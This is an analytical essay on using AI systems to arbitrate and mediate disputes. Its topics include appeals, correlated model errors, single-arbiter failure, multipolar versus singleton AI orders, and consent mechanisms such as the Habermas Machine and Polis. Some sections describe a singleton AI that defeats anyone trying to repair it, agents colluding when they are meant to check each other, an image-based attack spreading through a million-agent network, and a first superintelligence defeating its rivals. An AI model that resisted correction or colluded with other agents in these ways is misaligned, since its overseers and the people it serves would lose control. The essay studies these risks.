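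The human reviewer is the main safeguard, but Mondaq's *Would You Let AI Arbitrate Your Dispute?* notes that the AAA had published no firm guidance on how deeply the reviewer should examine the case. The claimant's \$2,500 payment covers administration and the reviewer's fee, so the reviewer can't spend many days on it. *Keeping Up With The Machines* adds that a first draft tends to shape the final version.

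By March 2026 the AAA's AI arbitrator had issued no awards, partly because both parties have to agree to use it, according to Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026). Simson found many lawyers reluctant to go first (*Excitement, Tinged With Skepticism, Over AAA's AI Arbitrator*, 2026). The AAA claims cost savings of 35 to 45 per cent, but with no awards issued, that figure could have come only from its own testing.

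A new California law may restrict such systems. From 1 January 2027, arbitrators may not delegate "any part of their decision-making process" to generative AI. According to Mayer Brown's *California Becomes First US State To Legislate Limits On AI Use* (2026), it is unclear whether the AAA's human review will satisfy courts and legislatures that insist on a human decision. Horton thinks an outright state ban on AI in arbitration could conflict with the federal Act, which might then override it.

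### Who could hear the appeal?

Running the same model again and averaging the results would reduce its random errors but not its bias. Suppose the right share for B is 40, but the model gives B 35 on average, with a standard deviation of 6 between runs. The average of 36 runs has a standard deviation of 1, but it is still centred on 35. Omer Er, a lawyer quoted in Mealey's International Arbitration Report's *International Arbitration Experts Discuss The Use Of An AI Arbitrator*, warns that a system trained on past awards may suppress novel legal arguments. The same system would probably suppress them again on appeal. A second run is more useful if B can add new evidence.

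A different model would catch some of these errors. If each model is wrong in 10 per cent of cases and their mistakes are unrelated, both will be wrong in 1 per cent. If the second model repeats half of the first one's mistakes, the figure is at least 5 per cent. Language models tend to make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* that on one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer 60 per cent of the time. If the two models disagree about B's share, someone still has to decide which is right.

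A human can check documents and citations, but can't read a million simulated negotiations. Delegates for A and B could argue about the award and point the human to its weakest steps. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan, Hughes and colleagues had people judge answers to questions about stories they couldn't read. The judges were right 88 per cent of the time after two models had debated the answer, compared with 60 per cent without help. But those questions had correct answers in the text. A human could use a debate to find out whether A has a buyer, but not which bargaining rule is correct.

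### Checking the result and checking the inputs

A reviewer can sometimes check a settlement without following the arbiter's reasoning. Given the parties' outside options and what each deal is worth to them, anyone can check that the settlement leaves neither party below its outside option. Checking that no other deal would be better for both is harder, because with many issues there may be billions of possible packages. But B needs to find only one improvement to contest the settlement. In the earlier example, B could prove that a plain 60/40 split was inefficient by pointing out that early payment would save B 6 and cost A nothing. B's delegate could search for such improvements, and A would have no reason to oppose them.

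These tests are weak, though. If A and B are dividing 100, and A's outside option is worth 20 and B's is worth 0, a 99/1 split passes both. A reviewer can add a third test, that the settlement maximises the Nash product (A's gain over its outside option multiplied by B's). Only a 60/40 split passes that test.

Even that test depends on the inputs. If A's outside option is falsely given as 40, the 70/30 split passes every test and B still loses 10. A zero-knowledge proof could show B, without revealing the figures in A's file, that the arbiter had applied the agreed formula to them. It could not show that the figures were true, so someone has to contact A's buyer to check them.

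### What appeals cost

A party can use an appeal to delay payment even if it has no chance of winning. Suppose the AI splits 100 between A and B 60/40, so that B owes A 60 today. An appeal takes a year, and either party could earn 10 per cent on the money. By appealing, B earns 6 on money that belongs to A. If the appeal costs B 1, B is 5 better off despite losing. B can also offer to drop the appeal if A accepts 55 now. A should agree, because 60 in a year is worth only about 54.5 today. B would then have negotiated the split from 60/40 to 55/45 using only the threat of delay.

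Safeguards against misuse of AI can cause delays too. The Chartered Institute of Arbitrators, a professional body, has a template order requiring notice and a chance to comment before a tribunal uses an AI tool. *Keeping Up With The Machines* warns that a party wanting delay could start separate disputes over these steps. An arbiter's operator could reduce the problem by having B pay the 60 into a separate account during the appeal, with the interest going to the winner. If an automated appeal took an hour, B would gain almost nothing by delay.

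Appeals can also replace correct decisions with wrong ones. If an arbiter is right 95 per cent of the time and a reviewer who starts afresh is right 90 per cent of the time, letting the reviewer decide doubles the number of mistakes. This is a good reason to limit a less reliable reviewer to clear errors, such as a forged letter or a sum that doesn't add up. Parties also often choose arbitration to end the dispute, and A can't safely spend the 60 while an appeal could still return it to B.

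The case for finality is weaker when one AI system decides thousands of disputes, because a flaw in it can affect all of them. Under the Federal Arbitration Act, a party has three months to give notice of a challenge. Investigators who need 200 settlements to detect a bias of 2 may take much longer than that. By the time they find it, most of the people who lost money will be too late to challenge their awards, but reopening every case would take money that the winners had reasonably treated as theirs.

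## Is one arbiter a single point of failure, and are many agents safer?

Suppose a thousand pairs of people like A and B each hire a different human mediator, and each mediator has a 5 per cent chance of being badly biased. About 50 pairs will get a biased settlement, and more than 70 would be surprising. If all thousand pairs use the same AI arbiter, and it also has a 5 per cent chance of being badly biased, the expected number is still 50, but the actual number will be either zero or a thousand.

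Bias is easier to deal with when it affects 50 settlements out of a thousand than when it affects all of them. The 50 losers can compare their settlements with the other 950 to help prove that theirs are abnormal, but if every settlement has the same bias, the losers have no normal ones to compare theirs with.

### How one arbiter can fail everyone

An arbiter could have the wrong values from the start. Its developers might train it on old divorce cases that recorded money carefully but barely recorded time with children, so it learns to give that time little weight. Every parent who cared more about the children than the house would be worse off, and their complaints would be hard to distinguish from those of anyone who had hoped for more.

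An arbiter with good values can still fail. A software update might make it misread outside options stated in pounds as thousands of pounds. If several states relied on it to supervise a ceasefire, even a day offline could be dangerous.

A hacker, a government or the company that runs the arbiter could also capture it. Suppose an intruder gains 2 from each settlement they bend, and breaking into an arbiter costs 5,000. An arbiter that settles 10,000 disputes would be worth 20,000 to the intruder, so attacking it would be profitable. If ten arbiters split the disputes equally, each would be worth only 2,000, and attacking any of them would lose money. But a single arbiter can also spend more on security. If each of the ten had a tenth of its security budget and cost only 500 to break into, the intruder would profit from attacking all of them.

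The worst failures are those that nobody can correct. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, whose powers include preventing any threat to its own existence and supremacy. The agency could be a world democracy, a tyranny or a dominant AI system. An arbiter for A and B is not a singleton, because courts can overrule it and its customers can leave. An arbiter that enforced settlements among all the major states would be much closer to one.

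A singleton is attractive because it could stop wars and arms races between separate powers, for example by making a rising state keep its promises. But if it can defeat anyone who resists its settlements, it can probably also defeat anyone who tries to repair it. A right of appeal would offer little protection if the singleton also controlled the court.

An arbiter that can be replaced can be safer than a more reliable one that can't. Suppose one arbiter has a 5 per cent chance of being badly wrong, but its users would notice and replace it within two years. Another has a 1 per cent chance, but nobody could replace it. Over a century, the expected time under bad settlements is at most 0.1 years with the first arbiter (5 per cent of 2) and 1 year with the second (1 per cent of 100).

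### Three arbiters instead of one

The obvious remedy is to use several arbiters. Whether this helps depends on how many must fail before something terrible happens. The figures here are illustrative, since nobody knows the real ones.

Suppose each of three arbiters has a 5 per cent chance of failing, independently of the others. If disaster requires at least two to fail, the risk is

3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ ≈ 0.7 per cent.

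If any one of them can cause disaster alone, the risk is

1 − 0.95³ ≈ 14 per cent.

So moving from one arbiter to three either cuts the risk to about a seventh or nearly triples it.

Now suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that a common cause, such as a flaw in software they all use, makes all three fail at once. Otherwise each has a 4 per cent chance of failing on its own, so each arbiter is about as reliable as before. The risk that at least two fail becomes

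0.01 + 0.99 × (3 × 0.04² × 0.96 + 0.04³) ≈ 1.5 per cent.

A small shared risk has doubled the danger. The table adds the figures for nine arbiters.

| Arrangement | All failures independent | 1% common cause |
|---|---|---|
| One arbiter | 5% | 5% |
| Three, and a majority must fail | 0.7% | 1.5% |
| Nine, and a majority must fail | 0.003% | 1.0% |
| Three, and any one can cause disaster | 14% | 12% |
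| Nine, and any one can cause disaster | 37% | 31% |

If arbiters can fail from a common cause, going from three to nine hardly helps, because the extra arbiters don't reduce the 1 per cent risk from that cause. When any one arbiter can cause disaster, it is slightly better for failures to happen on the same day than on different days, because three arbiters failing together is no worse than one failing alone.

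If a settlement takes effect only when two of the three arbiters agree on it, B is better protected against bad terms than against leaks. Two arbiters would have to fail for bad terms to take effect, but any one of them can leak the lowest share B would accept, because all three have read B's files.

A and B could insist that all three arbiters agree. If the arbiters fail independently, the chance that all three are faulty is about 1 in 8,000. But one faulty arbiter could then block a good settlement, and the chance that at least one is faulty is 14 per cent. That risk may be acceptable in a dispute over a house, which can wait, but not if the blocked settlement would have ended a war.

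### Do different models make different mistakes?

Language models tend to share mistakes, so three arbiters from three companies may be less independent than they look. Kim and colleagues found that when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, nearly twice the rate expected if they had picked wrong answers at random. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports the same trend, and also finds that a language model acting as a judge gives higher scores to models that resemble it. One arbiter may therefore be a poor check on another.

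Models from different companies can be nearly the same system. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between a Google model and one from a company called Writer, but when both models were wrong, they gave the same answer 99.87 per cent of the time. Someone who consulted both would get almost no independent second opinion.

Models also share mistakes on legal questions. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that answered a question wrongly chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3 per cent of the time, compared with 90.5 per cent for the best single model. At least one model had the right answer to 98.4 per cent of the questions, but the vote often failed to select it. Comparing the vote with the best model is a little unfair to voting, because the vote included weaker models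 and nobody can be sure beforehand which model will be best.

Comparing models in pairs can miss the most dangerous overlap, where all of them fail together. Suppose two groups of three arbiters handle the same four disputes. In the first group, all three arbiters fail in the first dispute, and a different one fails alone in each of the others. In the second group, none fails in the first dispute, and a different pair fails in each of the others. In both groups, each arbiter fails twice and each pair fails together once, so pairwise comparison shows no difference between them, even though all three arbiters fail together only in the first group.

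Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, measured how often this happens with 67 models from 21 providers. On 330 maths problems, every model failed the same 17, or 5.2 per cent. A statistical model fitted to the overlap between pairs predicted only 2.3 per cent, or about 8 problems. Seventeen problems is a small sample, and some may have had wrong answer keys, which would mark every good model wrong. But the result fits the idea that all the models fail some problems for a common reason.

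*Odds Law* (2026) gives a formula for how many independent voters a group of *n* is worth when the correlation between their votes is γ:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)γ).

Three arbiters with a correlation of 0.5 are worth 1.5 independent ones. A thousand arbiters with a correlation of only 0.1 are worth about ten. *Hidden Clones* (2026) estimated that 17 models from eight families, which answer questions about images, were worth between 2.5 and 3.6 independent voters.

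People harmed by an error that many models share may not be able to escape it by going elsewhere. Kim and colleagues simulated up to 20 firms that each used a language model to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. If 20 firms ranked applicants at random, about 0.3 per cent would get no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen model, about 20 per cent got none. Some of them were presumably unsuitable, so not all of these rejections were mistakes. But an applicant every model undervalued would have had nowhere left to apply, and a party misjudged by one arbiter might do no better with another.

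These studies mostly used questions with known answers, so they provide little evidence about whether separate arbiters would share bad values. The arbiters probably would to some extent, because developers train their models on much of the same text. Other failures should overlap less. A bad update at one company doesn't affect another company's model, and a bribed engineer can tamper only with systems they can access. Protection against capture depends on who controls the companies, and three arbiters offer little protection if one government can give orders to all three.

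Agents could also fail together without making the same mistake if they communicated and chose to act together. Three arbiters that did so would protect A and B no better than one.

### The case for many agents

In a draft paper on what they call the polarity problem, the philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively argue that several superintelligent systems would be safer for humanity than one. In their example, each new system has a 10 per cent chance of being aligned, meaning that its values match humanity's. If one system defeats all the others, humanity has a 10 per cent chance of a good outcome. If a large population of systems coexists instead, about a tenth of them will be aligned and can speak up for people. Humans might also gain influence by joining alliances, as small states do.

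The argument holds only if there are many systems and their chances of being aligned are independent. If each of ten systems has an independent 10 per cent chance of being aligned, the chance that none is aligned is still 35 per cent (0.9 to the power of 10). If every developer uses the same training method, and it works for all systems or for none, a hundred systems are no more likely than one to include an aligned system. The evidence on shared errors gives some reason to worry that the chances are not independent.

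Aligned systems also have to be useful to the other systems. In the earlier example of three parties producing 100, A and B gained by dropping C, who added little. If humans and their aligned advocates are in C's position, the other nine tenths could make a deal without them. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein worry instead that the systems might fight a long war in which humans would be civilian casualties. They think having many systems is the better choice if lasting conflict is unlikely enough.

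Supporters of a multipolar order, in which several independent agents hold power and none rules the rest, also argue that it lets developers learn from mistakes. If the first powerful system turns out badly but can't dominate the others, developers can study what went wrong and do better with the next, whereas with a singleton they have to get everything right the first time. Other systems may also be able to contain a dangerous one, much as societies contain criminals, provided most of them are trustworthy and attack isn't much easier than defence.

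In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind think that human-level general ability may first appear in a network of specialised agents that pass work to one another. They suggest that such a network could be "a more governable substrate" than a single system, because overseers can regulate what agents do to each other more easily than they can inspect one system's thoughts. For example, an overseer can read the offers that A's and B's delegates exchange, whereas one arbiter may settle the matter internally and leave no offers to read.

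Tomašev and colleagues propose that agents trade in a controlled market. Each agent would have an identity tied to a legal owner and, before taking on important tasks, would deposit money that it would lose for misconduct. If a delegate could gain 4 by cheating and keep it even when caught, and overseers caught half of all cheats, a deposit above 8 would make cheating unprofitable. Automatic circuit breakers would slow or stop trading when activity looked dangerous. The researchers don't trust any of these measures alone, but say the layers together would be robust enough if their failures were largely uncorrelated. A common cause could still make several layers fail together, particularly if the market uses one company's model both to trade and to catch cheats.

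### What goes wrong among many agents

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Cooperative AI Foundation, describes the dangers of having many agents. Agents with the same goal may fail to coordinate. Agents with different goals may end up in conflicts that leave them all worse off. Agents that are supposed to compete, or to check each other, may collude.

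The report includes a small coordination experiment in which researchers trained one copy of GPT-3.5, now a very old model, on American rules for making way for emergency vehicles, which require drivers to pull over to the right. They trained another on Indian rules, which require pulling over to the left. Although each copy followed a sensible rule, the two together failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for copies without the special training.

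This result complicates the case for making agents different so that they won't share mistakes, because the same differences can also keep them from working together. Torges's argument for one joint system rests on a similar clash between reasonable standards of fairness.

In a network, one agent's failure can also spread to the others. Hammond and colleagues describe research in which a single doctored image, passed between agents in ordinary exchanges, could compromise a simulated network of up to a million agents. The number of steps this took grew only with the logarithm of the network's size. For example, if the number of infected agents doubles at each step, 20 steps are enough to reach a million. Delegates that talk to thousands of others every day would therefore be exposed to this kind of spread in a way that a closed arbiter is not.

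Small unfairnesses can also add up across separate decision-makers, when a single decision-maker could offset them. Suppose three arbiters each award one indivisible object to A or B, whose claims are equal, and each breaks the tie alphabetically. A gets all three objects, though no arbiter has done anything very unfair. One arbiter in charge of all three awards could at least give B one.

Hammond and colleagues accept that one agent acting for several principals could partially solve some of these problems, but they say that making it respect everyone's values is far from straightforward. They also acknowledge that their report almost entirely leaves out the benefits of having many agents, such as greater robustness and less concentrated power. The report therefore shows that a system of many agents needs safeguards, but not that one arbiter would be safer.

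### Would a multipolar order last?

Many agents offer protection only as long as one of them doesn't defeat the rest. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein model this as a race in which the first powerful system prepares an attack while the second, which started later, prepares a defence. If both take equally long to become capable of acting at all, that time cancels out, and the first system wins if

attack time < lag + defence time.

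Suppose the second system is 15 days behind and needs 3 days to build a defence. Its defence is ready on day 18, in time to survive an attack that takes 30 days to prepare. If it is 60 days behind and the attack takes 6 days to prepare, it cannot build the defence in time.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein provisionally think that defence and the lag are each fairly likely to take longer than attack. Either would be enough for the first system to win. Their reasoning about defence comes from computer security. If a network has 100 flaws, and the attacker and the defender each find one at random, there is a 99 per cent chance that the attacker's flaw is still open. The defender's prospects improve as it gets close to finding and fixing all the flaws. On these estimates, the outcome they consider safer is the less likely one.

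Alliances could change that. A leader that could beat any one rival might lose to several together, so the rivals have a reason to ally. A short lead may also give only a small advantage. If training each improved version takes three to six months, a system that is a few months ahead completes only one or two rounds of improvement before its rivals catch up. This assumes that the rivals notice the threat in time and that the leader doesn't find a much faster way to improve.

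People could also try to use rules to keep the balance. Tomašev and colleagues propose taxes on dangerous accumulations of computing power and limits that tighten when a group of agents becomes too capable. But someone has to run the register of identities, hold the deposits and decide when to stop the market. Whoever does this becomes a new single point of failure, and Tomašev and colleagues list capture of the infrastructure among the problems regulators would have to manage. An authority that can only pause trading has less power to abuse than an arbiter that sets everyone's terms, but a pause can still decide a negotiation. If B's debt falls due on Friday and the market stays closed until Monday, B will be in a much weaker position when it reopens.

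## Can simulated bargaining be combined with real consent?

An arbiter has much less power to abuse if the terms it works out take effect only after ratification, meaning that each principal has actually accepted them. Human mediators worked this way long before AI, and researchers have begun to test versions in which a language model drafts the terms.

### Improving a deal the parties already have

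The decision theorist Howard Raiffa proposed a cautious version in *Post-settlement settlements*. The parties first negotiate a deal. They then tell a third party, in confidence, what they care about, and the third party looks for a deal that both would prefer. If either party vetoes it, they keep the original deal. Raiffa's *Negotiation Analysis Supplement* calls such a helper a "neutral joint analyst", part mediator and part game theorist. In *Congratulations, You Reached Agreement. Now Can You Make It Better?*, Weiss describes a way to do this without a third party, in which the parties ask each other whether they can improve the agreement before carrying it out.

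Suppose companies A and B share a laboratory and have to divide the machine time and the royalties from their inventions. Each spreads 100 points over the two issues, much as Craver (2012), in *The Benefits to Be Derived from Post-Negotiation Assessments*, has lawyers score what their clients want. A gives 60 points to the machine time and 40 to the royalties, while B gives them 20 and 80. Neither admits which issue it cares less about, for fear of having to concede it for little in return, so they split both equally. An analyst who sees both lists can do better by giving each issue mainly to the side that values it more.

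| Deal | A's points | B's points |
|---|---|---|
| Their own deal, half of each | 50 | 50 |
| A gets all the machine time, B all the royalties | 60 | 80 |
| The same, but A gets 6.25% of the royalties | 62.5 | 75 |
| The same, but A gets 35% of the royalties | 74 | 52 |

The first deal is now each company's outside option, so Nash's rule picks the third row. But neither company has reason to veto any of the last three rows. The veto ensures that neither loses by the change and leaves the analyst to decide which company gets most of the gain.

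Because A and B negotiated first, they have already exchanged facts and promises, and they can fall back on a deal they both accepted. But they still have a reason to mislead the analyst. If A claims to value the two issues equally, Nash's rule gives it 18.75 per cent of the royalties, which raises its true score from 62.5 to 67.5. B's score drops from 75 to 65, but B won't veto the deal, because 65 is still better than its fallback score of 50. Each company also has a reason to bargain harder in the first round, because the first deal sets the floor for the second.

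### One draft that everyone criticises

Parties who can't reach a first deal can use a single negotiating text. A mediator writes a draft and asks each side what is wrong with it, without asking anyone to accept it. The mediator rewrites it, collects more criticism, and asks for a yes or no only when further changes no longer help.

Roger Fisher and William Ury made the method famous in *Getting to Yes* (1981) with the example of Camp David. In September 1978, US President Jimmy Carter mediated there between Anwar Sadat of Egypt and Menachem Begin of Israel, keeping them apart for most of the talks. The American team wrote about 23 drafts in 13 days. Egypt wanted to regain all of Sinai, which Israel had captured in 1967, and Israel wanted no Egyptian army on its border. Under the final text, Egypt recovered Sinai but accepted limits on its forces there.

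Raiffa, in *Contributions of Applied Systems Analysis to International Negotiation*, describes how twelve countries from both sides of the Cold War used the method to found a research institute. Solly Zuckerman, the mediator, combined their rival proposals into one draft charter full of blanks, and the negotiators adjusted it towards their own preferences until all of them could accept it. No part was final until the whole charter was agreed, so a country could offer a concession without being bound by it.

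The negotiators' agreement on the charter depended partly on vague wording, which Raiffa calls "creative obfuscation". The charter referred to "modern societies" because nobody could agree on "advanced" ones. A French legal expert's question about what the phrase meant delayed the charter by three months. An AI drafter could catch every such ambiguity, but it might then lose deals that the parties could accept only because each interpreted the words differently.

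An arbiter could also predict the parties' objections and work through a thousand drafts before showing them one. That would save time, but only the parties' real objections can give the arbiter facts it doesn't have. If a draft had B paying A on the first of the month, B might mention the debt. The parties would still learn little about each other, because each would hear the other's concerns only through the arbiter.

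### The Habermas Machine

In 2024, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues at Google DeepMind published an AI version of this process, the Habermas Machine. Small groups of people each write a paragraph on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafts many statements of the group's common ground. A second model predicts how each member would rank them, and the system counts those predicted rankings as votes. The members then rank the leading drafts themselves and criticise the winner. The system revises it, and the members choose between the old and new versions. The simulated vote therefore only selects which drafts the members rank.

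In experiments with 5,734 people in total, participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56 per cent of the time. Groups were also less divided afterwards. The simulated election contributed more to this success than any other part of the system. It relied on a fairly small model trained on people's actual rankings. This model predicted the rankings better than a much larger general-purpose model did.

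Researchers have since proposed a way to use the system with larger groups. A thousand residents would start at 100 virtual tables of ten, and the machine would combine the tables' statements ten at a time, then combine the results. Residents could read the statements at each level. The researchers also suggest showing people the machine's predictions about them so they can correct mistakes. They say both ideas still need testing.

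Participants in the original experiments supplied the opinions, corrected the draft and could reject it, but they never spoke to one another. They also had nothing to lose by endorsing a paragraph about the voting age. A and B might both endorse a statement that the split should reflect what each contributed, then disagree about whether it should be 60/40.

### Advisers, coaches and delegates

*Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026) examined how much of the bargaining people would hand over if they had the choice. In the study, 243 people played the chip-trading game of Qian and colleagues in groups of three. Each group played three games, each with a different kind of help from the same language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. An adviser suggested a move, which the player could change; a coach commented on a move the player had drafted; and a delegate moved for the player, who couldn't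 stop it. Players could ignore the help on any turn.

When researchers asked participants which kind of help they would want next time, 44 per cent chose the adviser, 19 per cent the delegate, 15 per cent the coach and 21 per cent none. Yet in an earlier experiment, groups did best with the delegate. Groups without AI secured 53.7 per cent of the largest possible joint gain. Groups with access to the delegate secured 8.4 percentage points more, compared with 2.6 for the coach and 0.6 for the adviser.

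The researchers call the delegate's effect significant in the abstract, but the p-value rises from 0.03 to 0.10 after they correct for testing three kinds of help. The result, about 62 per cent, also looks suspiciously good, because AI agents playing all three seats in simulations reached 59.5 per cent and people used the delegate for only about half of their offers.

There is clearer evidence that people don't always follow the advice they get. Players who asked the adviser for an offer changed it 29 per cent of the time, more often to a smaller trade than a larger one. Only 30.5 per cent changed their offers after hearing from the coach. In the games with an adviser, accepted trades that began as AI suggestions produced about 20 per cent more joint gain than trades the players devised alone. Players had 60 seconds for each turn and spent more than ten of them waiting for the model, so some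 may have ignored good advice because they were rushed.

The researchers call this interference a "human filter". It looks like a pure loss in the game, because the experimenters had assigned every chip a value and the model had all the relevant information. Outside the laboratory, B might cut an offer because of a debt missing from the model's data, and the filter would then bring private information into the deal.

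Players kept control of every offer they made when they had an adviser, but with a delegate they consented only to handing over the turn. Under all three arrangements, though, the other players could refuse any trade, so the experiment provides little evidence about an arbiter that acts for everyone at once.

### Mediating the choice of agent

Madmon and Tennenholtz, in *Agentic AI Design Should be Mediated to Promote Social Welfare*, propose that a mediator step in earlier, when the parties choose which AI agents to send. In one of their invented examples, two firms pick models to negotiate a contract, and the second can add a tool that looks up market prices. Without intervention, both pick cheap models, the second firm uses the tool, and each gets a payoff of 3.90. If the platform bans the tool, the total payoff rises from 7.80 to 8.47, but the first firm gets 4.62 and the second only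 3.85, so the second would have vetoed the ban.

Madmon and Tennenholtz also used data from bargaining between 13 language models. They calculated that limiting both parties to one company's models, excluding an outdated one, would raise their total payoff by 11.3 per cent. Recommending a pair of models, and giving the parties vouchers if both followed the advice, would raise it by 29.6 per cent. The vouchers would cost about 10 per cent of the original total. No people took part in the bargaining, and the models are now old.

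A party offered a voucher can turn it down and send whichever agent it likes, and the agents still negotiate the deal, whereas a ban removes that choice. In both cases the mediator decides what to maximise, and raising the total can leave someone worse off. Madmon and Tennenholtz acknowledge this and suggest that designers could require an improvement for everyone.

### When a veto is worth little

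How well a veto protects B depends on what happens if B uses it. In the laboratory example, B could reject a bad proposal and keep 50 points. If the arbiter makes the first proposal and B would get nothing by rejecting it, B may have to accept 5 out of 100. The mediator can also make the consequences of refusal worse. When Sadat prepared to leave Camp David, Carter warned him that leaving would damage Egypt's relations with the United States.

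Whoever writes the proposal can exploit a bad alternative. In the 1970s, Thomas Romer and Howard Rosenthal analysed this power in votes on school budgets. Suppose voters want a budget of 100 and dislike overspending and underspending equally. If rejecting the proposal leaves a budget of 90, they will accept anything up to 110. If rejecting it leaves 40, they will accept up to 160. They can say no in both cases, but in the second they can end up with a budget 60 above what they want.

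An arbiter could give up some of this power by offering a menu of deals. A and B could choose among several versions of the laboratory deal, with different shares of the royalties. They would still have to negotiate over which one to take, but they could no longer settle for half of everything by mistake. Raiffa recommends something similar for large negotiations, where specialists on one group of issues would bring back a range of efficient deals instead of a single compromise.

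### Who says yes, and have they read it?

When a state ratifies a deal, the people it affects may have no veto. Raiffa's example is a trade agreement that benefits both countries but badly hurts some farmers or industrial workers. If those groups can block the agreement, everyone else loses a small gain. If they can't, the country can ratify it without their consent. Raiffa proposes that the winners compensate the losers, and an arbiter could build that compensation into the terms.

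Ratification was a real test of Israel's consent to the Camp David accords. Begin left the removal of Israeli settlements from Sinai to a vote of parliament, which approved it by 84 to 19. But the accords also set out a plan for the West Bank and Gaza, and no Palestinian representatives took part in the talks.

A vote by millions of people can be a formality. If a computed settlement covers 40 issues and each citizen can only say yes or no, someone who objects to five of them has no way to show which five. One vote is also so unlikely to change the result that few people will study the terms.

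There are too many small deals for B to review each one easily. If B's delegate makes 200 a day and each takes 30 seconds to read, B would spend 100 minutes a day reading them. Zhu and colleagues suggest, but have not tested, a veto window, in which the AI's action goes ahead unless the user objects in time. They warn that much of the benefit disappears if users feel they have to check everything. But if B never looks, B's silence is no evidence of whether B accepts the terms.

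B could check four deals a day at random. If 5 per cent are bad and B can recognise them, B has a 19 per cent chance of finding one each day and will almost certainly find one within a month. By the end of that month, about 300 bad deals will have gone through, and B will have to contest them afterwards. Checking the largest deals first would limit the damage. But B would still be consenting to a procedure rather than to each deal, since B will never see most of the terms.

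### Agreement found and agreement reached

Even a large number of genuine yes votes may not amount to a settlement. On Polis, an open-source platform best known for its use by Taiwan's government, people submit short statements and vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on other people's, but they can't reply to one another. The software groups people who vote alike and labels statements that are popular in every group "consensus".

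In *Computing consensus*, Connor (2026) argues that this turns consensus from something people achieve by talking into a pattern that a computer finds. She quotes Rogier de la Rive Box, who leads a Dutch civic association that tried Polis once and dropped it. He saw no meaningful connection between the statements the software identified as points of consensus, and he thinks people can reach consensus only through discussion in person. Connor found no other public criticism like his, though some Polis supporters agree that the platform can't replace discussion.

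Polis's developers have also tried asking Anthropic's Claude to write new statements likely to win broad agreement. Connor warns of "illusions of consensus", in which bland statements are widely acceptable but don't address the underlying conflict. People may have no reason to vote against a bland statement, even though they can.

The method can help show where to begin. It might reveal to a city that most drivers and most cyclists want a safer bridge, which angry public meetings might have hidden. But suppose 80 per cent of residents agree that the city should widen the bridge, and 80 per cent agree that it should not raise taxes. At least 60 per cent must agree with both. If the city can't widen the bridge without raising taxes, it still doesn't know whether those residents would give up the wider bridge or accept higher taxes, and they may not know either until someone asks them to choose.
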